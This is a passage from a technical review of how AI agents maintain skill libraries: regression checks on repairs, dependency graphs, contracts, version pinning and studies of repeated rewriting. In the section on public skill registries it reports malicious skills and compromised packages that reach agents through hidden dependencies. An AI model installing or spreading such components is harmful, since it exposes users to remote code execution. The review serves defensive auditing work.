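PSN rarely reversed a change it had applied. With GPT-5-mini, it reversed four changes in 131 iterations (3.1%), three because of errors in the restructured code and one because of lost performance. With Qwen3, it reversed twelve in 180 iterations (6.7%), six for each reason. These rates understate how often restructuring went wrong, because PSN restructures only once every 5 to 10 successful runs, so most iterations involve no restructuring. The low rate of performance reversals could mean that the earlier checks removed most of the harmful proposals, as Shi and colleagues believe, or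 that three tasks often fail to reveal the harm. Rerunning every affected caller after each change would distinguish between these explanations, but they report no such test.

### Repairs get a narrower test

PSN checks repairs less thoroughly than restructuring, even though a repair is supposed to change what a skill does and restructuring is supposed to preserve it. The repair algorithm immediately replaces the old skill in the library with the new one. PSN then runs the failed task again and, if it still fails, uses the new feedback for another round of repairs, until the task succeeds. A separate program looks for calls to functions that don't exist, but PSN never tests the repaired skill on other callers' tasks.

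One sentence in the appendix says that weaker models produce more "optimization regressions" that the performance monitor catches, which could mean that the monitor sometimes detects bad repairs too. But the appendix introduces the monitor as a safeguard for structural changes, and the procedure described there reverses only those.

The difference matters because repairs are much more common than restructurings. The researchers classified 1,059 repair records, while PSN applied 96 restructurings. Most revisions to the library therefore had to pass only the task that prompted them, just as the robot arm's agent kept its faster `move_to` after its packing task finished on time.

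PSN already has most of what it would need for a broader check. After a repair to `setupCraftingTable`, it could look up the nine direct callers in its graph, run each one from a suitable starting state and compare the result with that caller's postconditions. This would be a simple form of regression test selection. Stored skills run without calling the language model, so the check would mostly take game time, plus any model calls needed to judge the results.

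Such a test could check only the effects that PSN has recorded as postconditions. PSN also keeps adjusting these postconditions to match what it observes. If a repair changes what a skill produces, PSN could later adjust the postconditions to fit the new behavior, and the test would then pass. A regression suite would need to keep the old postconditions until something other than the repaired skill's own results justified changing them.

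### Results against Voyager

PSN outperformed Voyager most clearly at making a diamond tool. With GPT-5-mini, PSN made one in all six runs, after an average of 35 iterations, while Voyager made one in two of six. If the two agents were equally capable, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. With Qwen3, PSN succeeded in all six runs and Voyager in one. PSN used about 3.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task as Voyager, but a run to the diamond tool cost only about $1.76.

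Repairs seem to account for much of this advantage. In an earlier version of the paper, PSN without its repair step made iron tools in all three runs but never a diamond tool. Forbidding edits to stored skills would therefore hurt the performance of an agent that starts with no skills.

A fixed library does well if someone has already written the right skills. ODYSSEY, another Minecraft agent, has 183 human-written skills that never change. On its first attempt, it reached all six goals on the way to a diamond tool. PSN reached 67% of them on the first attempt and all of them by the third, with 30 skills it had written itself.

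The researchers also tested whether a single reorganization could give Voyager's library the same benefits by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure 58 Voyager skills. It wrote seven general skills, turned 20 of the old skills into short calls to the new ones, and left 38 unchanged. On a fixed sequence of nine tasks, from mining wood to making an iron pickaxe, the restructured library had a success rate of 0.6875, compared with 0.8462 for PSN.

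They conclude that restructuring works best when an agent does it continually and checks the results in the game, but the evidence is thin. They don't give the number of attempts. The smallest whole numbers that produce these rates are 11 successes in 16 attempts and 11 in 13, and if those were the actual counts, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also give no result for Voyager's library before the restructuring, so the experiment can't show whether the change helped or harmed it. PSN had also repaired its skills, which alone could explain the gap.

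The retention comparison is the most relevant to regressions. The agents learned a sequence of tasks and, after mastering each new one, retried the earlier ones. The *skill retention rate* is the share of these repeat attempts that succeeded. PSN kept most of its earlier abilities, while Voyager's rate fell from 86% to 0% as the tasks became harder. The project page gives PSN's rate as "near 100%" in one caption and 50–100% in another.

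The number of runs behind these figures isn't reported, and Voyager's 0% for the diamond pickaxe is especially uncertain. Voyager made a diamond tool in only two of six runs in the main experiment, so there may have been very few repeat attempts to count. The cause is also unclear. Voyager doesn't repair its skills, so it may have overwritten some of them or retrieved the wrong ones as the library grew.

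To measure retention, the researchers had to keep a list of tasks the agent had mastered and retry them as the library changed, as a regression suite does. They used the results to score the agent afterward, but PSN did not use them to accept or reject repairs. Two later systems, Skill-V and FinSkillOps, do use their own stored cases for that purpose.

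## Finding what depends on a skill in public and maintained libraries

PSN can list a skill's callers because its skills are code and each call names the function it uses. Most public skills are written instructions by many authors, and hardly any declare what they use. Anyone who wants to retest the callers of an edited public skill has to work out the links from the text or get every skill to state what it needs and produces.

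### Reading dependencies out of the text

Jia and colleagues took the first approach. In June 2026 they downloaded 1,434,046 skills from GitHub, about 87% of those listed in a public registry called SkillsMP. Their tool, SkillDepAnalyzer, processes each skill in four steps:

1. It reads the header for the skill's name, version and description, and for any field that looks like a list of dependencies.
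2. It searches the instructions and scripts for other clues, such as an installation command, a reference to another skill or a call to an online service.
3. It judges each clue in context. An installation command counts as a dependency immediately. A passing mention of a software package counts only if the package exists in a registry and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it.
4. It finds each skill that the text refers to, analyzes that skill in the same way, and continues until there is nothing new to follow.

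Authors often copy and rename skills, so the tool also compares repositories and file paths when it looks for a referenced skill. If it finds a name but no matching skill, it records the reference without adding a link to the graph.

To validate SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers separately listed the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on 1,581 and settled another 11 by discussion. The tool found 98% of the dependencies on the final list, and 92% of those it reported were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.95. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a general-purpose model, scored 0.52 on the same task because it listed related items that the skills didn't need and missed dependencies that were only implied by a file path. On 100 further skills with chains of dependencies three to five levels deep, SkillDepAnalyzer again scored 0.95, though it missed 7% of the dependencies.

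These scores may slightly overstate how well the tool works. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include plenty of dependencies, and false alarms could be more common among ordinary skills. The list also covers only dependencies that the text expresses, so the tool would miss links like the one between the sales spreadsheet and the chart-drawing skill in the earlier example.

### A few shared skills and many circles

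Only 8.92% of the public skills directly use another skill, so a revision to somebody else's skill isn't a concern for most of them. More use software packages (15.48%) or online services (22.25%).

As in PSN's library, the links that do exist are concentrated on a small number of skills, so editing a few skills can affect many callers. The 20 most used skills receive 14.12% of all links between skills, and the links are more concentrated than those in npm by a standard measure of inequality.

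Those callers are harder to find because 58.73% of skills share a name with another skill. In 99.31% of these cases the files behind the name differ, so a caller that gives only a name could refer to any of several procedures. Version numbers would help, but only 20.12% of skills have one in their header, and only 1.40% have a field that could declare dependencies.

Among the skills with dependencies, 30.41% also lead into at least one circle of skills that refer to each other. The largest circle that Jia and colleagues describe has 140 skills about storing bitcoin. Every skill in a circle indirectly calls every other, so a rule that retests all callers after an edit would retest the whole circle each time. Much of that work might be unnecessary, because the study also counts optional dependencies, and an edit to a skill that the caller rarely opens may change nothing.

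A skill can also depend on far more than its own text mentions. The skill windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no packages. The tool followed those three and reached 1,938 components, 1,754 of them software packages.

A reviewer who approves a skill after reading only that skill can miss something dangerous in its dependencies. Jia and colleagues searched for six kinds of suspicious text, such as commands that download and run remote code. Depending on the kind, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had the suspicious text only in their dependencies. For example, 47 skills depended on a repository-management skill with a suspicious command, and 44 of them had no such command in their own files.

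These were text matches, not confirmed attacks. The share was much lower for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, with 26 of the 194 affected skills (13.40%) affected only through a dependency. The figures also describe a single day, and a later revision could make a harmless dependency dangerous, as in the bank-wire example.

### Asking each skill for a contract

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, took the second approach. Their system, SkillOps, looks for defects that build up in a library, such as duplicates, missing checks and mismatched interfaces, and repairs them between tasks. It describes every skill with a five-part *contract*. For the chart-drawing skill, the contract might be:

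- **Precondition:** a spreadsheet of sales figures exists.
- **Operation:** the code or instructions that draw the chart.
- **Artifact:** an image file.
- **Validator:** a check that the image isn't blank.
- **Failure modes:** known problems, such as a missing column heading.

SkillOps compares the contracts to find four kinds of links between skills. A *dependency* link means that one skill's artifact meets part of another's precondition. A *compatibility* link means that one skill's output is the right type of input for another. *Redundancy* links join skills with equivalent preconditions and artifacts, and *alternative* links join skills that reach the same goal by different operations. If two skills have a dependency link but no compatibility link, SkillOps puts an adapter between them to convert the output.

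This method could find the link between the spreadsheet and the chart, which SkillDepAnalyzer would miss. But it compares types, so it can miss an edit that changes a result without changing its type. Suppose the first skill starts exporting revenue in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Its artifact is still a spreadsheet of sales figures, so every link stays the same, but the chart is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The validator still passes the chart because the image isn't blank.

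### Spreading risk along a chain

SkillOps also gives each skill a risk score between 0 and 1. The score starts from local evidence, such as a high failure rate or a missing validator. SkillOps then spreads risk along the dependency links by repeating this calculation:

new R(s) = (1 − α) · L(s) + α · max R(u)

L(s) is the skill's local risk, and u is any skill whose output s uses. The maximum is the highest risk score among those skills, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much of that risk passes to s. Because α is less than 1, the scores always converge.

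For example, suppose a chain has three skills: `export_sales` writes the spreadsheet, `draw_chart` uses it, and `write_report` uses the chart. Their local risks are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.5. The formula doesn't cover a skill that uses no other skill, so we assume that `export_sales` keeps its local risk of 0.9.

| | `export_sales` | `draw_chart` | `write_report` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
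| Round 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Round 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.325 |

In round 1, `draw_chart` scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. In round 2, that increase raises `write_report` to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325, and further rounds change nothing. SkillOps adds a validator to any skill that lacks one and scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, `draw_chart` would get a validator even though its own record is good, but `write_report` would not.

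The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to what needs retesting. First, it halves the contribution of `export_sales` at each link, from 0.45 in the chart's score to 0.225 in the report's, but a wrong sales figure is just as wrong in the report as in the chart. Second, the scores respond to problems SkillOps has already observed. Switching to thousands of dollars causes no failure, so the scores would not change. When the robot's agent sped up `move_to`, more packing tasks finished on time, which could have lowered the skill's risk score just as handovers became more dangerous.

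### What the SkillOps experiments tested

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They counted a task as a success only if the agent's plan exactly matched the reference sequence of high-level actions. With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of 185 tasks. According to the abstract, this was 8.8 percentage points above the best baseline, a planner using GPT-4o-mini.

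Much of that lead may come from information about the task. In a separate comparison, the GPT-4o-mini planner received the same structured task descriptions as SkillOps and also scored 79.5%. Without those descriptions, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%. The paper says the baselines in the main experiment had the descriptions too, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The 200 skills in the main experiment were also real and had not been deliberately damaged. A better measure of maintenance comes from a test in which Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, whose success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. In another test, SkillOps's success rate fell to 71.9% without its maintenance step, which suggests that maintenance helps more when the agent is built around the contracts.

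For larger libraries, the researchers used a script to add duplicates and damaged copies. The script made six kinds of defective skill:

- copies under a new name
- copies that refer to outdated software
- skills with no validator
- skills with missing files
- skills with the wrong output type
- skills with overly narrow labels

In the 2,000-skill library, only 229 skills were distinct originals. SkillOps reduced this library to 749 skills and succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, compared with 49.4% for the next best agent. The other agents had no structured task descriptions in that comparison. In separate runs where they did, SkillOps reached 83.8% at 2,000 skills and the best of the other agents reached 80.4%.

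None of the six defects resembles a plausible edit that makes a working skill subtly wrong. The repairs also follow fixed rules that depend on how the script caused the damage. If a skill has lost a file, SkillOps looks for another skill with the same text and restores the file from there. That works in a library full of copies, but if an agent overwrites its only copy of a skill, there is nothing to restore from unless somebody kept the old version.

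Spreading risk along the links raised the success rate by only 0.5 points at 1,000 skills and 0.6 points at 2,000, which is one extra task out of 185 each time. Song and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that spreading risk doesn't currently improve task success, because the planner ignores validators when it chooses skills.

### Three kinds of history

Some systems keep old versions of skills. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, which stores skills as small programs that can change an agent's next action. For example, if the agent is about to answer a question without having read any source, a skill can make it search first. When HASP accepts a revision, it saves the new program under the next version number and leaves the old one on disk so researchers can replay earlier runs. A separate file records each decision and its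 review scores. While the agent works, HASP loads only the newest version of each skill.

SkillClaw (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fuller explanation of each change. Many users' agents share its skill library, and another agent revises the library every night using records of the day's work. The revising agent is instructed to read a skill's whole history before editing, so that it doesn't undo an earlier fix. It must then save the current text as, say, v3.md, and write an evidence file, v3_evidence.md. This file lists the sessions that prompted the change, how earlier versions performed, and which parts the agent means to keep. The agent doesn't have to record which other skills use this one. The history also accumulates in only one of SkillClaw's two modes. In the other, the system rebuilds the agent's workspace each round and the local history is lost.

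*SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) records changes to the links between skills instead. A language model first builds a graph from what each skill does and needs, so it can link cooling an object to picking it up even though the two skills' descriptions have little in common. Agents then add, remove or relabel links as they learn from tasks. The system logs each change with a reason, a task identifier and a time, and never alters old entries. The log makes it possible to reverse a mistaken link, but it doesn't contain the text of the skills.

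| System | What it saves | What an agent uses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HASP | Every version of a skill, with decisions and review scores | The newest version |
| SkillClaw | The previous text and the evidence for changing it | The version accepted overnight |
| SkillDAG | Each change to a link, with reason, task and time | The current graph |

SkillDAG's graph would give an incomplete list of a skill's callers. An agent can add a link on the evidence of a single task, and nobody has to confirm it. The system also rejects any dependency that would create a cycle, so that agents don't follow prerequisites forever. This rule would exclude some real links among the 140 bitcoin skills, and a search for callers would miss them.

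The links seem to help agents choose skills, which is their main purpose, but the evidence that editing them helps is weak. On 140 ALFWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 94 times when it could edit the graph and 89 times when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Why a full history doesn't protect callers

Changing a skill in HASP can affect its callers even though every old version is still on disk. HASP always keeps three of its web-search skills active because the rest of the library relies on well-formed searches and clean results. One of them, `retrieval_failure`, shortens search queries of more than 15 words and was at version 2 when Liu and colleagues printed it. Suppose version 3 shortens queries further and starts dropping people's middle names. HASP would then load version 3 instead of version 2, searches would return different pages, and a skill that warns the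 agent about people with similar names would have different results to check.

SkillClaw made a real edit of this kind. Its skill `git-push-with-auth-fallback` saves a programmer's work to a file when the agent lacks the credentials to upload it. The system accepted a revision to this skill on each of the first three nights of the experiment, and the second revision made the names of the saved files consistent. This was a sensible improvement, and Ma and colleagues report no harm from it. But if another skill had looked for a file under one of the old names, it would have failed to find it the next morning. Although the saved history would contain the old name and the reason for the change, the other skill would still get a file with the new name.

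SkillClaw tests revisions overnight before releasing them. It runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day and has a model compare the results. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared library doesn't get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements. Their conclusion holds only for the tasks the system tests, so a caller that nobody used that day gets the revision without being tested with it.

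A version history is most useful after something has gone wrong, because someone can find the edit responsible and restore the old text. But in a library that runs only one version of each skill, restoring the old text for one caller also takes the improvement away from all the others. To avoid that, each caller has to be pinned to a specific version.

### What pinning prevents and what it preserves

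If the fallback skill were pinned at its first version, the other skill would still find the file it needs, and the code that runs would still be what the reviewer approved. The pin has to cover the whole dependency chain, as a lockfile does, or revisions to indirect dependencies will still take effect.

Jia and colleagues found 3,413 public skills that depend, directly or indirectly, on axios, a JavaScript package that attackers had compromised. Of these, 98% depended on it only indirectly, through other dependencies. The installation instructions didn't pin a version, so each new installation could fetch whatever release was current. Pinning an earlier release would have kept the compromised one out, although a pin made during the attack would have kept it in.

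In the same study, Jia and colleagues found copies of `clawhub1`, a known malicious skill, in a repository that didn't belong to the account originally reported for it. Other skills there could still depend on the copies. A copied skill behaves like a pinned one, because changes to the original don't reach it. But copying often also loses the record of where the skill came from, so nobody knows to replace it. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers keep a lockfile-like record of each dependency's exact version, repository and path. Such records would let someone search for everyone who has a bad skill, though the skill would still have to be removed.

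None of these studies pinned individual callers and measured the effect, but two give a rough idea of how much performance is lost if nobody revises the library at all. In HASP's web-search experiments, keeping the library fixed lowered accuracy by one point at most. When the researchers trained the agent on its best-scoring attempts, accuracy was 59.3% with a fixed library and 60.3% with one that kept changing. With a different training method, the fixed library did better, at 62.5% compared with 56.7%. Accuracy fell much further, to 36.3%, when HASP accepted new skills without running them or having a model review them.

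SkillClaw's results suggest a greater loss from keeping old skills. Over six simulated days with eight users, scores in four task categories rose by 6 to 12 points. An agent that kept the first day's skills would have missed the gains that came from revisions, though not all of them did. The score for safety tasks rose from 24% to 32% after a night when the system retested existing skills but changed none. In the other three categories, accepted revisions preceded gains of 6 to 10 points.

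The harm from missing an update also depends on what the update changes. A caller that misses a slightly better way to summarize messages loses far less than one pinned to the faulty bank-wire skill. The caller's tests may never reveal such a fault if they passed when it was already there.

Pins therefore need upkeep. A library could pin every caller by default and treat each new version like a Dependabot update, moving the pin if the caller's own tests pass. If nine skills used SkillClaw's fallback skill, its three accepted revisions would have required 27 such decisions in three nights. Most could be automatic, but choosing which tests to run would require a reliable list of callers.

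Known malicious versions need a faster response. Jia and colleagues propose an audit command, like npm's, that searches a skill's whole dependency graph and reports confirmed problems. A library could use the report to block a dangerous version immediately, even if some callers pinned to it stop working until somebody finds a replacement.

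## What repeated revision does to written skills

Pins and version histories keep a skill's old text available, but callers need that protection only if revisions change what the skill does. This is hard to tell by reading a written skill, because a reworded sentence may mean the same as before and a new one may not change the model's behavior. In 2026, several research groups measured the effects of such revisions.

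### Edits to 3,159 public skills

Wang and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 3,159 revised skills from 856 code repositories. They compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 skills whose text had changed. Most edits were small, and consecutive versions were typically less than three days apart. The median skill grew by 18 words overall.

Of these revisions, 55% added or deleted a rule or a numbered step, 19% changed examples or code but no rule, and 14% changed only prose. The program that sorted the lines missed most rules phrased with words such as "must" or "never", so 55% is probably too low. An AI agent or bot signed 37.6% of the revision commits, compared with 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. Agents therefore seem to make about the same share of skill revisions as of other commits, though these counts miss any agent that leaves no signature.

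Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied a larger collection of 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits. Most changes added detail or refined existing content. Developers paid less attention to steps that check a result or recover from a failure. Edits meant to make a skill more secure seldom lowered the risk reported by a security scanner. Huang and colleagues therefore call for regression tests that check what an edit achieved, regardless of what the developer intended.

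To measure the effect of an edit, Wang and colleagues wrote *probes*, requests that a model can handle correctly only by following a particular rule. For example, the last version of the note-organizer skill adds a line telling the agent to read an index of the user's projects. The probe asks the agent to put a note about a marketing strategy in the right project folder but doesn't mention the index. An answer passes if it contains the path to the index. Across 16 models, none of 80 answers passed with the old version, and 43 passed with the new one.

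On 300 probes of this kind, the average pass rate of 16 open-weight models rose 41 percentage points, from about 25% to 66%. Agents that had to carry out the request gained less. With the skill already in the prompt, four agents took the required action 23 points more often, but when they had to open the skill themselves, the gain was 12 points. Human judges who didn't know which version an agent had used rated the finished work of three agents correct 10 points more often.

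Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or file path missing from the old skill. These figures apply only to requests that need the new rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of later commits in the relevant part of a project need it.

### Rules that a revision leaves alone

A useful new rule could still do harm if the extra text made the model less likely to follow the old rules. To test for this effect, called *dilution*, Wang and colleagues built 1,349 probes around lines that were identical in the first and last versions of a skill. If revisions dilute a skill, models should follow those lines less often in the last version.

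The researchers found no dilution from revisions that changed only prose or examples. On the 154 probes from such revisions, four models followed the unchanged rule 1.7 points more often with the new version, which is within the 8-point difference the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. The probes could detect a real loss, since the same models followed the rules 57 points less often when they saw only the skill's name and description. In another test, with 300 probes and five models, removing the unchanged line lowered compliance by 24 points.

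Length alone did little harm either. Wang and colleagues detected no effect on an unchanged rule when the text around it grew, but new rules became less effective in crowded prompts. The gain from adding one fell from 42 to 27 points when the skill filled three-quarters of the space available to the model. In prompts of about 40,000 tokens that resembled a working agent's, a new rule produced about two-fifths of the usual gain.

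This is reassuring about small edits to wording, but the paper's main text gives no comparable figure for revisions that changed another rule. Those edits are riskier because a new rule can conflict with an old one. For example, if someone told note-organizer to file marketing notes without opening any other files, the agent might stop following the line about the project index, even though the line would still be there.

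The probes also overrepresent rules that name a command or path, because a program can search an answer for those words, and underrepresent prohibitions and rules about permissions. They test only rules in the edited skill, not the behavior of other skills that call it.

Other evidence suggests that edits often affect tasks they weren't meant to improve. *SkillFocus* (2026) describes a system that picks out the tasks that depend on one capability and revises a skill to improve that capability. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, the first accepted edit raised the score by 46.1 points on the 89 tasks it targeted and by 16.1 points on the other 31. On a different benchmark, an accepted edit did not change the score on its three target tasks but raised the score on 86 others by 8.1 points. The system tests the whole skill before it accepts an edit, and these side effects were improvements on average,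 but some individual tasks could still have got worse.

### Rules that a revision deletes

Deleting a rule has a much clearer effect. Wang and colleagues built 245 probes from rules that maintainers had removed and compared answers with and without each rule. Without the rule, compliance fell by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models, a drop about three-quarters as large as the gain from adding a rule. The loss produces no error message because the model still answers, but without the missing step.

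Whether the drop is a regression depends on why the maintainer deleted the rule. For 24 rules that maintainers had replaced, compliance fell by 58 points, which is presumably what they wanted. For 27 duplicates, compliance fell by 12 points, though deletion should have changed nothing. These samples are small, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The comparison does suggest that repetition can be useful, and that removing a repeated line to tidy a skill may make the agent skip a step.

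Skills that call the edited one could lose the rule too, but the deletion probes didn't involve a second skill, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

A maintainer who adds a command usually knows something the skill lacked, but a model asked to improve a skill may have nothing new to add. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested an extreme case of this. They gave a model an expert's skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the text. The model saw no tasks, test results or reviews. It then revised its own output in the same way, for thirty rounds in total. An agent built on the same model then used the skill.

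The main test was SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in areas such as finance, office work and software engineering. A program checks the result of each task. Across six models, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the experts' skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. It fell 7.1 points after the first rewrite, nearly half of the total loss, and was down 10.9 points by the fifth. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points after its first rewrite, but by the thirtieth all six had lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points.

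The skills no longer helped on two other benchmarks. Accuracy on logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. Accuracy on medical calculations fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% the models scored without a skill.

To allow for chance, Guo and colleagues repeated the SkillsBench comparison sixteen times with GPT-5.6-Luna. The rewritten skills did worse every time. The agent solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one. The reverse was true of only two tasks.

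### A pull toward what the model already knows

Guo and colleagues explain that the loss occurs because a model rewriting without feedback can draw only on the existing text and its own ideas about the topic, which they call its *prior*. Each rewrite can then bring the skill closer to what the model would have written unaided.

To test this, they had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. Another model then judged which items appeared in each of the ten skills written unaided and which survived the rewriting.

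Suppose an expert's skill for submitting expense reports has two instructions. The first is to check the total. The second is to put the day before the month, because the company's form misreads other date formats. A model would probably include the first instruction in all ten of its own skills. The date instruction would appear in none of them, because the model would have no information about the form, so that instruction would be *outside the prior*.

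Averaged over the three benchmarks, 84.2% of items that appeared in all ten unaided skills survived thirty rewrites, compared with only 23.1% of items absent from all ten. On SkillsBench, of the absent items that vanished in the first rewrite, 6% were back by round thirty, compared with 30% of other lost items.

A second model might not notice the loss, because the models' priors had similar gaps. When an item was outside one model's prior, it was outside another's 82% of the time, compared with an expected 48% if the gaps were unrelated. A reviewing model that saw only the rewritten skill would probably fail to supply the missing date instruction too, so it would need the original for comparison.

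### Restoring the lost knowledge

To test whether these losses caused the lower scores, Guo and colleagues put the missing items back into the thirtieth rewrite. They first removed any weakened or altered versions of those items, so the restored text wouldn't contradict them. The table gives average pass rates as percentages.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
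|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Lost items within the prior restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, about 60% of the loss, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. But the paper's loss rates imply that rewriting had removed about 1.8 times as many items outside the prior as within it, so the two restorations recovered roughly the same number of points per item.

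Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by deleting up to about a quarter of each original skill, taking the same number of words either from items outside the prior or from the rest. The pass rate fell by 4.6 points when they cut items outside the prior and rose by 0.6 points when they cut the others. They tested only two models, with one run per task. Scores in the repeated evaluations of GPT-5.6-Luna had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so chance could account for the difference.

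The clearest support comes from τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents that follow a written policy for an airline or a shop. After thirty rewrites of the policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%. Restoring the lost items outside the prior raised it to 48.2%, while restoring the other lost items left it at 23.2%. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%, and the same two restorations brought it to 37.8% and 19.5%, respectively. The test covered only two policies, but the result makes sense because a company chooses its own rules, and a model can't work them out from general knowledge.

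Lost knowledge therefore explains much of the decline, but restoring every lost item still left the SkillsBench pass rate 4.4 points below the original. The remaining gap could come from text the model added or from restored items put in unhelpful places.

The same method can help without any rewriting. In a technique called SkillDiff, Guo and colleagues tagged the items outside the prior and added a note asking the agent to follow them as written. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points. Finding these items takes 21 model calls per skill. A maintainer could use the resulting list to decide which lines an agent mustn't rewrite, a safeguard that Guo and colleagues suggest but haven't tested.

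Most skills will go through fewer than thirty unguided rewrites, but the 7.1-point loss came after just one, so it is relevant to any well-meant cleanup. The experiment left scripts unchanged and used one preselected skill for each SkillsBench task, so it didn't measure how rewriting a skill affects its callers.

### Similar losses in other documents

Models also lose content when they have specific editing instructions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second task undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back in date order, which should restore the original ledger. After 20 edits, the three frontier models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models averaged 50%.

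Results depended heavily on the type of document. Of the 52 types, Python code was the only one that most of the models preserved almost perfectly. Skills written as code may therefore survive repeated editing better than skills written in prose. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less.

Task experience can also crowd out useful knowledge. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a small model that kept updating an agent's written notes about household tasks. At a late stage, 21 of the 38 notes began with nearly the same advice to turn on a desk lamp, which applied to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. This repetition had displaced an earlier note that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside anything.

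### Updating skills after a software release

Leaving a skill alone is also risky, because the software it describes may change. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, call this *silent staleness*. The skill still loads and its content hash is the same, but some of its instructions are now wrong. Code that calls a changed dependency has the same problem.

One example is Flask, a Python framework for building websites. Version 2.3.0 removed a setting called `FLASK_ENV`, along with related features. A skill written for version 2.2.5 referred to them in a table, in its instructions and in a script, and all three needed an update.

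The benchmark covers 105 releases of 57 software projects. For each release, two models wrote skills for the older version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. People then identified 12,217 lines across these skills that the new releases had made obsolete. An agent receives the old skills and all the code changes, and has 50 turns to update the skills.

The agent can err by leaving an obsolete line unchanged or by editing a line that was still valid. *Recall* is the share of obsolete lines that the agent removed or revised. *Precision* is the share of the lines it changed that were obsolete. The F1 score combines the two.

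| Model | Affected files it found | Changed lines that were still valid | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 24.0% | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 27.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74% | 28.6% | 47.0% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 53% | 25.9% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.4 edited too much. It dealt with 74.6% of the obsolete lines, the highest recall of the six, but its precision was 55.7%. MiniMax-M2.5 edited too little, with a recall of 22.6% and a precision of 74.9%. The median release made 92 lines obsolete. At these average rates, GPT-5.4 would leave about 23 of them in place and alter about 55 valid lines, while MiniMax-M2.5 would leave about 71 and alter about 7.

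These scores are an imperfect measure of harm. They count any change to an obsolete line as a success, even if the replacement is wrong, and any change to a valid line as an error, even if the meaning stays the same. Two judging models gave GPT-5.4 the lowest score of the six for keeping valid information, so some of its extra edits probably did remove useful guidance. Duan and colleagues didn't run agents with the updated skills, so the effect on actual tasks is unknown.

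They tested whether agents would do better if told which skill files contained obsolete lines. On 20 of the hardest releases, this raised the average F1 from 32.8% to 45.0%, and the best model reached 62.3%. A complete record of which skills depend on which parts of the software would provide much the same information. It would help, especially with weaker models, but an agent would still have to find the wrong lines within each file and correct them without damaging the rest.

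Duan and colleagues included only releases that had made some lines obsolete, so the benchmark can't show how often skills become outdated. Stronger models have appeared since they ran it and would probably score higher.

### What a comparison of two versions can reveal

The revisions that helped drew on new information. In the public histories, added rules worked best when they contained a command or path that the skill had lacked. In Repo2Skill-Evo, agents could check each edit against the code changes, and the better agents fixed most of the obsolete lines. The models in the thirty-round experiment had no such information, and they discarded knowledge that only the expert had supplied.

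The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used requests that needed the new rule, while Guo and colleagues used ordinary tasks. Together, the results still favor small edits with a stated reason over general rewrites. Feedback alone may not prevent rewrites from losing detail. Guo and colleagues point out that the developers of another system, ACE, reported this problem when models rewrote text using feedback. ACE makes incremental updates to avoid it.

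A line-by-line comparison works well for small edits because it lists every deleted line, so a reviewer can ask why a rule was removed. After a full rewrite, nearly every line may differ, and the comparison can't distinguish a rule the model reworded from one it weakened. In the SkillsBench rewrites, 53% of the lost items outside the prior had disappeared completely. Another 29% remained in a weaker form, for example as an optional step.

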